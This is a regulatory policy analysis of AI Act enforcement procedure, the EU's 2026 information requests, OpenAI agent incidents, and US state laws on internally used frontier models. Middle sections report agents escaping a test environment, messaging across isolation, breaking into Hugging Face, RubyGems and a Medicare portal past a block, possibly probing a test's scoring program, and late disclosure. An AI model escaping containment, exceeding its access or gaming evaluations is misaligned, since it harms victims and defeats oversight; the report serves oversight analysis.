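The July amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems than it has over the underlying models. When a developer builds a system on its own model, the Office can enter and seal business premises in the EU, question staff there, and order the company to keep documents. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. That is the same percentage as the CMA's, and it is too low to make a very profitable developer answer.

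An inspection of a chatbot might also turn up evidence about the model behind it. The AI Act says information from such inspections can be used only for the Act's purposes, which seems to permit its use in a case about the model. But the AI Office can enter only premises in the EU, and the largest developers keep much of their staff and equipment elsewhere.

Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows that the draft published in March would have allowed as few as 14 days. The reply may run to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, and must be correct, complete and not misleading. The implementing regulation doesn't mention an oral hearing. Three weeks may be too short to repeat a complicated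 evaluation, so a provider that disputes the Commission's test results will often need an extension.

After receiving the preliminary findings, a provider can ask for the Commission's file. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names can usually see the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers. They must not show these documents to the provider's own staff. If they go to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation ending, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

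This arrangement protects other companies too. Suppose the Commission judges one developer's safeguards inadequate partly because a rival's are much better. The accused developer needs to test that comparison, but the rival doesn't want a competitor to learn how its safeguards work. An outside expert can check the comparison without passing on the details. In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold a document even from the outside experts, if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

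The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. The five years restart whenever it requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting any time the case spends in court. A provider therefore can't avoid a fine by stalling until the period ends, although its model will be obsolete long before that.

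### What the Commission may assume

The implementing regulation contains several default rules, all of them about procedure.

| What goes wrong | What the Commission may do | How the provider can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the preliminary findings arrive late | Ignore them | Ask for an extension, with reasons, before the deadline |
| A company doesn't identify its business secrets or justify its claims when asked | Treat the documents as containing none | Mark and explain each secret within the time limit |
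| A file is unusable, contains malware or has a signature that nobody can verify | Treat it as never received | Correct it within a reasonable time after the Commission points out the fault |

The rule on late comments at least lets the Commission choose whether to consider them. As with Nippon Steel's late data, it is usually better for an AI regulator to read the comments and penalise the delay separately.

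The rule on business secrets works well because it puts the burden on the provider, the only party that can say which of ten thousand pages would help a rival. Without a default, the provider could mark every page as secret and leave the Commission's staff to argue about each one. The Commission may reject even a properly made claim, but it must then give a week's notice. If the provider objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

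Digital documents count as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, so a provider that submits its reply on the last afternoon could miss the deadline if the Commission doesn't acknowledge it until the next day. The Commission must acknowledge replies to preliminary findings without delay, but a rule based on when the provider sent them would be fairer.

None of these rules makes up for missing evidence about a model. The Act does presume that a model has systemic risk if its training compute is high enough, but that presumption doesn't extend to whether a provider has broken the rules.

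### Questions a company need not answer

EU law also limits which questions the Commission can force a company to answer. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice considered an investigation into price-fixing among plastics producers. Orkem, a French chemicals company, argued that the Commission could not make it give evidence against itself.

The court found that companies have no general right to silence in such investigations. The Commission may require a company to state facts and hand over documents, even if these help prove an infringement. But it may not force the company to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission must prove that itself. The court therefore accepted questions about when producers had met and who had attended, but struck down those that would have made Orkem admit the purpose of measures on prices or describe a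 system for sharing out sales quotas.

Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation mentions this limit. EU courts would probably apply it anyway, because the court derived it from the general right of defence, and fines under the AI Act resemble those in competition law. In 2021 the same court recognised a broader right to silence for individuals who face punitive fines. Article 101 applies to providers, but the broader right would matter if the EU made executives personally liable.

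For an AI developer, the distinction would roughly mean that the Commission could require the company to say which models took part in a test and which of them could reach the internet. It could also demand staff messages about the test, even one that read "we skipped the risk assessment". It probably couldn't make the developer explain why its precautions had been inadequate, since any answer would admit that they were. The Commission would do better to ask what the precautions were, who approved them and when, and then judge for itself whether they were adequate.

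Some questions fall in between. If Article 55 required a developer to assess a certain risk, answering "no" when asked whether it did so comes close to a confession. The Commission can avoid this problem by asking for the assessment itself, because under *Orkem* it can demand documents, and a developer that has none will struggle to hide that. The limit therefore hinders the Commission only slightly, as long as the law requires developers to keep written records.

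### Whether silence proves the breach

Suppose the Commission asks a provider for its assessment of whether its models could escape from a test environment, and the provider doesn't reply. The Commission can fine the provider for not replying. It is less clear whether the Commission can also conclude that the provider never made the assessment, or that its models are dangerous.

Nothing in Articles 91 to 93, Article 101 or the implementing regulation permits that conclusion from silence alone. Under Article 101, failure to answer is a separate ground for a fine. By contrast, Article 16 of the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, adopted in 2022, lets the Commission decide on the facts available when a company doesn't cooperate. If a company withholds the information needed to tell whether a payment from a foreign state benefited it, the Commission may treat it as having benefited. The EU legislature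 had therefore written such a rule two years before it passed the AI Act, and a court would be reluctant to add one that the legislature had left out.

The Commission is willing to act under the subsidies rules when a company withholds information. According to Sorainen (2026), it has reached the preliminary view that the online retailer Temu failed to comply with several document requests and didn't cooperate properly with an unannounced inspection in Ireland.

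*Orkem* gives a second reason against treating silence as proof under the AI Act. If a company may refuse to admit an infringement, the Commission can't be allowed to treat that refusal as an admission. But this argument applies only to the few answers that would amount to a confession, so it doesn't cover a developer that withholds ordinary test results.

A developer's silence can still count against it when the Commission has other evidence. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice held that one side's evidence may be strong enough to require an explanation from the other, and that if the other side gives none, a court may find the case proved. Suppose that server logs from a hacked company show an attack coming from a developer's test environment, and staff messages show that nobody had checked whether the environment was sealed. If the developer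 then offers no explanation, the Commission could reasonably find, based mainly on the logs and messages, that it had failed to assess the risk.

The Commission needs little inference to establish that a provider has broken a duty to have or publish a document. A provider that hasn't published a summary of a model's training data has broken Article 53, unless it still has extra time to comply for that model. A provider that can't produce its technical documentation has probably broken the duty to keep it, but this would establish only a record-keeping failure, not that the model could help somebody make a weapon.

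Because the Act has no facts-available rule, a developer may gain by staying silent. Let R be what it would lose if it answered truthfully, S the fine for silence, and p the chance that the Commission proves the underlying breach without its help. Silence pays if

S + p × R < R, or S < (1 − p) × R.

If a truthful answer would cost the developer with a €30 billion turnover a €300 million fine and €1.5 billion in profits from a withdrawn model, R is €1.8 billion. If the Commission imposes the maximum €900 million fine for silence, it needs at least a 50% chance of proving the breach to make silence unprofitable. If it imposes €300 million, it needs about an 83% chance. These figures ignore the profit the developer earns during the investigation, which makes silence even more attractive.

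With a rule like the one for foreign subsidies, p would be close to 1 and a provider would almost never gain by staying silent. The legislature could reasonably add such a rule for a narrow question, such as whether a provider ran a test that the Act required. When the question is whether a model is dangerous, a temporary restriction would be better than a presumption, because it protects the public without requiring the Commission to state something it doesn't know.

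### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported them by 26 August, so Mätzler's date is more plausible.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered how they secure their models, how independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the developers monitor them once they are on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

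News reports are less specific about who received what. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that the Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies on both subjects. The Commission did not name them. Borak reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that some were Chinese.

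The second set was a good choice for a new regulator. Anyone can see when a company hasn't published a summary, so the AI Office didn't have to guess who was withholding something. It started with companies that had stayed silent in two ways and gave them a deadline. The first set was harder because a developer's description of its security can sound thorough, and the AI Office can't easily tell what is missing. To improve its chances of finding out, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

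In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the initial request and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. By then the Commission had written again to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on a report by Euronews, the Commission considered these voluntary disclosures insufficient and in October demanded detailed information about the incidents.

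On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe and which models caused them. The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said these didn't give the Commission an overall picture. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* says the replies arrived on 24 November.

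The Commission was probably right to ask again rather than treat the earlier answers as insufficient and move to an evaluation under Article 92. Testing a model in November would reveal little about how many incidents had happened in the summer, and the companies' own logs were the obvious place to look. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. In that case a partial answer may be honest, and the remedy is a duty to keep better logs.

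On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, 102 days had passed since the first requests, and the Commission had not announced any finding of a breach or any fine. It also faced political pressure from President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

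Any proceedings will have to deal with an objection to the Commission's authority. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Constantin (2026) also reports this dispute in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as replying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

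That reply is attractive as policy, because an attack harms a company just as much whether or not the model responsible was on sale. But it is awkward as law, because it makes the developer's duties depend on how the test turns out. A developer has to assess the risk of an escape before the test begins, when, on the official's account, the rules don't yet apply. The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks from developing them as well as from selling them. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

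The dispute also affects whether a developer must answer the Commission's requests. The Commission may request information to check compliance with the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover a test, a developer could argue that it may withhold the test's records and that the Commission can't fine it for doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic replied anyway, but a less cooperative developer could make that argument in court before handing over any logs.

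## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026: overseers informed late or informally

The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models only because it already knew about them. In three incidents in 2026, OpenAI's *agents* (AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into or misused other organisations' computer systems. Hugging Face noticed one of the intrusions itself. Outside researchers traced an attack on RubyGems to OpenAI four months after it happened. The Australian government learned about an intrusion into a Medicare website from an email OpenAI sent to a mailbox for public tip-offs.

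### Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had found an intruder in its systems that month. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and some of them had escaped from the test environment. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they were probably responsible. OpenAI then said so publicly, as LaPresse's *Usa, OpenAI denuncia incidente “senza precedenti”* (2026) reported on 22 July.

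The European Commission heard about OpenAI's role before the public did. On 31 July, its officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before publishing, according to The Indian Express. The officials expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up more formally. A private briefing is quick, which helps when an attack may still be going on, but officials will find it hard to hold the company to what it told them. The fines for misleading answers to information requests probably don't cover voluntary briefings.

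OpenAI also filed a formal report about Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. The filing date is unclear. On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) linked this report to a different incident, in which thousands of agents had used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as their own message board. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report that incident. Perhaps Regnier meant the Hugging Face report and some journalists misunderstood him. The Commission could prevent such confusion by publishing the date of each report and the incident it concerns, without the contents. Outsiders could then also see how long each developer took to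 report.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, whereas news reports such as Hardwareluxx's described agents looking for the test's answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not remove the main reason for the break-in.

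OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone investigate. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the outside investigations of incidents like this one were voluntary and that their narrow scope left important questions unanswered. It adds that EU law doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident. An investigator who works with the developer's permission can report that a log is missing but can't demand it. If such an investigator finds no evidence of further intrusions, an overseer should be less reassured than if its own inspectors had searched the records and found none.

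By early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings over such incidents.

### RubyGems: four months without a culprit

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download software packages written in Ruby. On 12 May a member of its security team announced that it was dealing with a major attack. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. So RubyGems too noticed the attack almost immediately, but it didn't know who was behind it.

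On 11 September the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author, and that the agents had opened 49 of the same files as the German wiki agents, which OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. This evidence wasn't conclusive, since anyone can put "oai" in a package name, but OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the platform.

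OpenAI's account is milder than the researchers'. OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The researchers say that agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unreported security flaw. In a statement quoted by Euractiv, OpenAI said it could not confirm this. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, RubyGems staff reviewed their records and found no evidence that anyone had stolen keys this way, though the researchers would not rule it out.

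RubyGems discovered the flaw only in July. If OpenAI had noticed its agents' behaviour in May and told the registry, RubyGems might have fixed it two months sooner. Late notice is risky even when the intruder does no damage, because a criminal may be the next to find the same weakness.

The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the registry it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible explanations, both of which he thought were bad: OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and decided not to get in touch. A less sinister version of the second is that staff had found the attack and were still checking the facts, which is the explanation OpenAI gave for its delay over Medicare. Its statement on RubyGems referred to a continuing review of its agents'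 activity, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

A week after the researchers published, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. By early December, the Commission had not announced any decision that the lack of a report broke the law. To reach one, it would have to establish when OpenAI learned of the attack and whether the attack was serious enough to require a report.

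### When a developer has to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act sets no number of days for "undue delay", but it defines a serious incident by the harm that results. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the German wiki incident hardly fits this definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account pointed to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and filling an inactive wiki with messages falls well short of serious harm to property.

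The RubyGems attack is a closer case because it disrupted a working service for several days, but it isn't obviously above the threshold either. Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

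Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment, breaks into a hospital's network, reads a few files about staff parking and stops. The developer could argue that it has nothing to report because the hospital has suffered little. If the same agent had found the controls for the hospital's ventilators, the result might have been a disaster. The harm depends mostly on what the agent happened to find, but the escape and the break-in are equally alarming in both cases, and the overseer needs to know about them. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether the threshold applies, and if it stays silent, the overseer may never have a chance to disagree.

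The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, partly fills this gap. According to Hennis, the Act never mentions near misses, but the Code directs signatories to consider them when identifying risks and reassessing their safety frameworks. However, it requires them to report only serious incidents. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a developer less reluctant to report a doubtful case.

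GovAI would go further and make developers report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. This could give the AI Office more reports than it can handle. A narrower rule would mostly avoid that problem by requiring a developer to report whenever its model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company, whatever the damage. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Even with a separate report for each organisation, a small office could have read them all. Reporting thresholds are a difficulty outside the EU too. GovAI notes that officials in California thought the Hugging Face attack fell below their state's threshold.

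### The Medicare portal

During an internal OpenAI test, an agent researching public spending on medicine tried to get information from a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The website blocked the request, but the agent found a way around the block and reached non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

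Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened. The agent got into Medicare early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of agent runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare intrusion. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.

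OpenAI's email gave a reasonable amount of technical detail and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September, nine days after the email. A minister's adviser had suggested contacting the institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September.

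The government was also reluctant to publish early. On 18 September its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's head of cybersecurity said he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The website had been offline for three days by then, which weakened the case for secrecy as a way to stop other people from exploiting the flaw. The government may have needed more time to check its other systems, but the episode shows that an overseer can have its own reasons for delay, particularly when it is also the victim.

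OpenAI attributed the 29-day gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a weak excuse, since Services Australia confirmed the flaw five days after the email arrived, weekend included. OpenAI had many other incidents to check, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. It could also have raised the breach in person. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the government formally heard about it. The meeting doesn't show that Altman was hiding the breach, since the security team's finding may not have reached him.

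### What the Australian inquiry obtained

Australia's parliament set up a committee on AI in August, before anyone in government knew about the intrusion. On 6 October, the committee questioned OpenAI in public. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised.

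The committee wanted to know why OpenAI had waited and why it hadn't contacted ministers. Kwon said the company had wanted to learn more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. He promised that OpenAI would in future notify the victim even before it fully understood what had happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The government's security had missed the intrusion, so its knowledge of the incident depended on the honesty of the company responsible.

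The committee got candid answers about motives and procedures, but it was relying on Kwon's word. The detailed chronology came later, on 23 November, when the minister responsible for Services Australia released the government's emails and messages after a senator requested them. They cover in detail what officials did after 10 September but contain very little about what OpenAI did in the four weeks before.

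On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, and proposed a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

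The government had meanwhile ordered its own rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting this recommendation creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The government also plans a new AI regulator and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by a model. It published the recommendations without the review's findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't judge how well the recommendations address what went wrong.

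OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics reports that the agent's access broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Ministers expect to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

The table counts days from the start of each incident. It uses 11 May, the date of the main wave, for the RubyGems attack, and Australian dates for Medicare.

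| | Hugging Face | RubyGems | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident begins | 11 July | 11 May | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | 20 July (day 9) | Date not known | By 12 August (day 54) |
| OpenAI notifies an authority | Before its public statement | No formal EU report by 18 September (day 130) | 10 September (day 83) |
| OpenAI's role becomes public | By 22 July (day 11) | 11 September (day 123) | 24 September (day 97) |

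In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the intrusion and at least another 29 to disclose it. Each delay could have been shortened by a different rule. If the law had required notice within three days of discovery, the email would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent it. If OpenAI had checked its agents' logs every week but still taken 29 days to validate what it found, the government would have heard by 25 July. With both rules, it would have heard by 29 June. The last two dates assume that a weekly check would have spotted the intrusion.

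A reporting deadline alone can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. The Code of Practice gives signatories deadlines in days, but they run from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a developer can avoid them by not looking. The law should therefore also require developers to monitor their agents, just as it should require them to run tests.

This kind of monitoring seems feasible. Kwon said that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He credited this with enabling OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Developers can also look outside their own systems. Hennis points out that the Code lists public forums and software repositories among the places a signatory may monitor. RubyGems announced on 12 May that it had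 been attacked, and a developer that searched the malicious packages for its own name might have recognised its agents within days.

OpenAI could find old incidents only because it had kept its logs. If it had deleted them after 30 days, its August review would have found nothing about an intrusion on 19 June. GovAI therefore recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep. Searching that data can be expensive. OpenAI said in early October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes with around 7,000 specialised chips. A smaller developer couldn't afford that, but it would have far fewer runs to search, and it could avoid most of the search by monitoring continuously. If a developer destroys logs that it had a duty to keep, an overseer has good grounds to draw an adverse inference about what they contained.

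GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell which developer an agent belongs to. With those, RubyGems might have known in May which developer to contact, and the Commission could have learned about the attack from the victim. An overseer that hears from victims depends less on developers' reports and can use the victims' accounts to check whether those reports are complete.

Disclosure also has to reach someone who can act on it. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. An overseer can easily fix the problem of where reports go by publishing one address and having somebody read its messages around the clock. But timeliness and completeness conflict, since OpenAI was late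 partly because it was trying to be complete. A law could require a short notice within three days (which system, when, and whether the intrusion has stopped) and a full report a month later.

HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, and GovAI recommends testing a similar arrangement. This is sensible, but a developer that discovers an incident months later, after the deadline has passed, would gain nothing by reporting it. It would be better to reduce the protection gradually after the deadline, so that the penalty for reporting late is always smaller than the penalty for not reporting.

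Faster reports would still leave some facts in dispute. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether its agents tried to steal keys from RubyGems, and each side has only part of the evidence. The company has the agents' logs, while the researchers worked from the packages the agents left behind. An independent investigator with a legal right to both sets of records could probably resolve the dispute. The experts whom the Australian committee wants to place inside AI companies could start investigating before anyone deletes a log or settles on an official account. They would need the right to report directly to the government, because otherwise the developer would still decide what the overseer hears.

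## US state laws and AI models that are never released

A government can place experts inside an AI company only if it knows the company is building powerful models. When a developer sells a model, an overseer will hear about it from customers, researchers and competitors even if the developer says nothing. An overseer rarely gets such reports about a model used only inside the company. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers such models.

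Models that are never released may be riskier than the ones on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that developers often use internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems on the company's servers, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

### Asking about a model nobody has heard of

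Kwon and Casper describe how oversight normally proceeds. A regulator establishes jurisdiction over an activity, compels the company to disclose information, assesses whether the company is complying, and enforces the rules if it isn't. With an internal model, the regulator can get stuck at the first step. To establish jurisdiction, it may need to know how much computing went into the model, what the model can do and how staff use it. But it can't compel the developer to reveal these facts until it has established jurisdiction.

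All three state laws define a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it over the next six months. The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the laws cover the model, but nobody outside the company could have noticed when it crossed the threshold.

More power to demand information doesn't solve this problem. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model that doesn't comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that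 a company could break such a law for years with a powerful internal model, and that nobody would find out unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

They slightly overstate how hard it is for outsiders to see internal use, since Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed when OpenAI's agents attacked them. But an overseer that waits for victims to complain will learn about a dangerous model only after it has done damage.

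The EU has a similar gap. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers most general-purpose models that developers use internally. But the Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market. For a model used only internally, the Commission mainly receives a high-level description of the developer's safety processes, plus reports of any serious incidents.

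### Who has to come forward

A legislature can avoid the problem by making developers identify themselves. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company, its main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. Because the rule covers developing and operating a model, it applies even to a company that has never released one.

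The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has almost the same rule but requires renewal every year. California's SB 53 has no such rule (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so the state has to work out for itself which developers the law covers.

New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the developers that have filed statements, which will let a competitor or an employee spot a missing name. But the list won't show which models a company has, so a developer could file its statement without disclosing a new internal model. Both states could probably fix this without new legislation, because each state's law lets an agency decide what the statement must contain. The agencies could ask for the training compute of every frontier model in internal use. A developer might object that the legislature only meant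 to collect contact details, but New York's law also lets regulators consider additional reporting requirements.

A more serious gap is that registration and the duties on internal use apply only to *large* frontier developers, which all three laws define as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, trained an extremely capable model and sold nothing would not have to register with the states or report to them on internal use. It would still have to report the worst incidents, but the civil penalties for not reporting them apply only to large developers, so it could ignore that duty with little consequence.

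The revenue test was presumably meant to spare small companies, but it may also exempt a company that has little revenue because it never releases its best model. The states could close this gap by covering any developer that spends more than a set amount on computing, whatever its revenue.

New York's law also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a developer could keep an internal model out of its scope by training and running it elsewhere.

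California's legislature seems to have anticipated some of these difficulties. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definitions, so that people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Outsiders cannot easily check training compute or a private company's revenue.

### What the three laws require

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
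|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Nobody | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Reports on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
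| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but some duties start in 2028 |

SB 53 was the only one of the three in force in December 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. It isn't clear whether California has penalised anyone under it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the first official reports on incidents and employees' disclosures are not due until January 2027. Those reports will be anonymised, so they may not show whether anyone has been penalised.

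New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

Each law requires large developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover risks from internal use, and developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they make of those risks.

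The state receives only a summary, without the data behind it, and Kwon and Casper point out that none of this lets regulators verify what a developer tells them. The word "any" is also a problem, because a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it would probably be breaking its own framework.

The framework must also explain how the developer reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but none of the laws defines "extensively". If 40 engineers rely on a model for most of their code, the developer could still call this use an experiment. New York's regulators could define the term, for example by the total computing that a model uses while working inside the company. According to Kwon and Casper, such a limit is hard to game but may not track risk very closely. That imprecision seems acceptable if crossing the limit only triggers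 a report.

Quarterly reports can also miss gradual changes. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a developer assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March the model's capabilities may be very different. But the developer writes its own criteria for which changes matter, and it may have judged each change too small to disclose.

### Incidents inside the company

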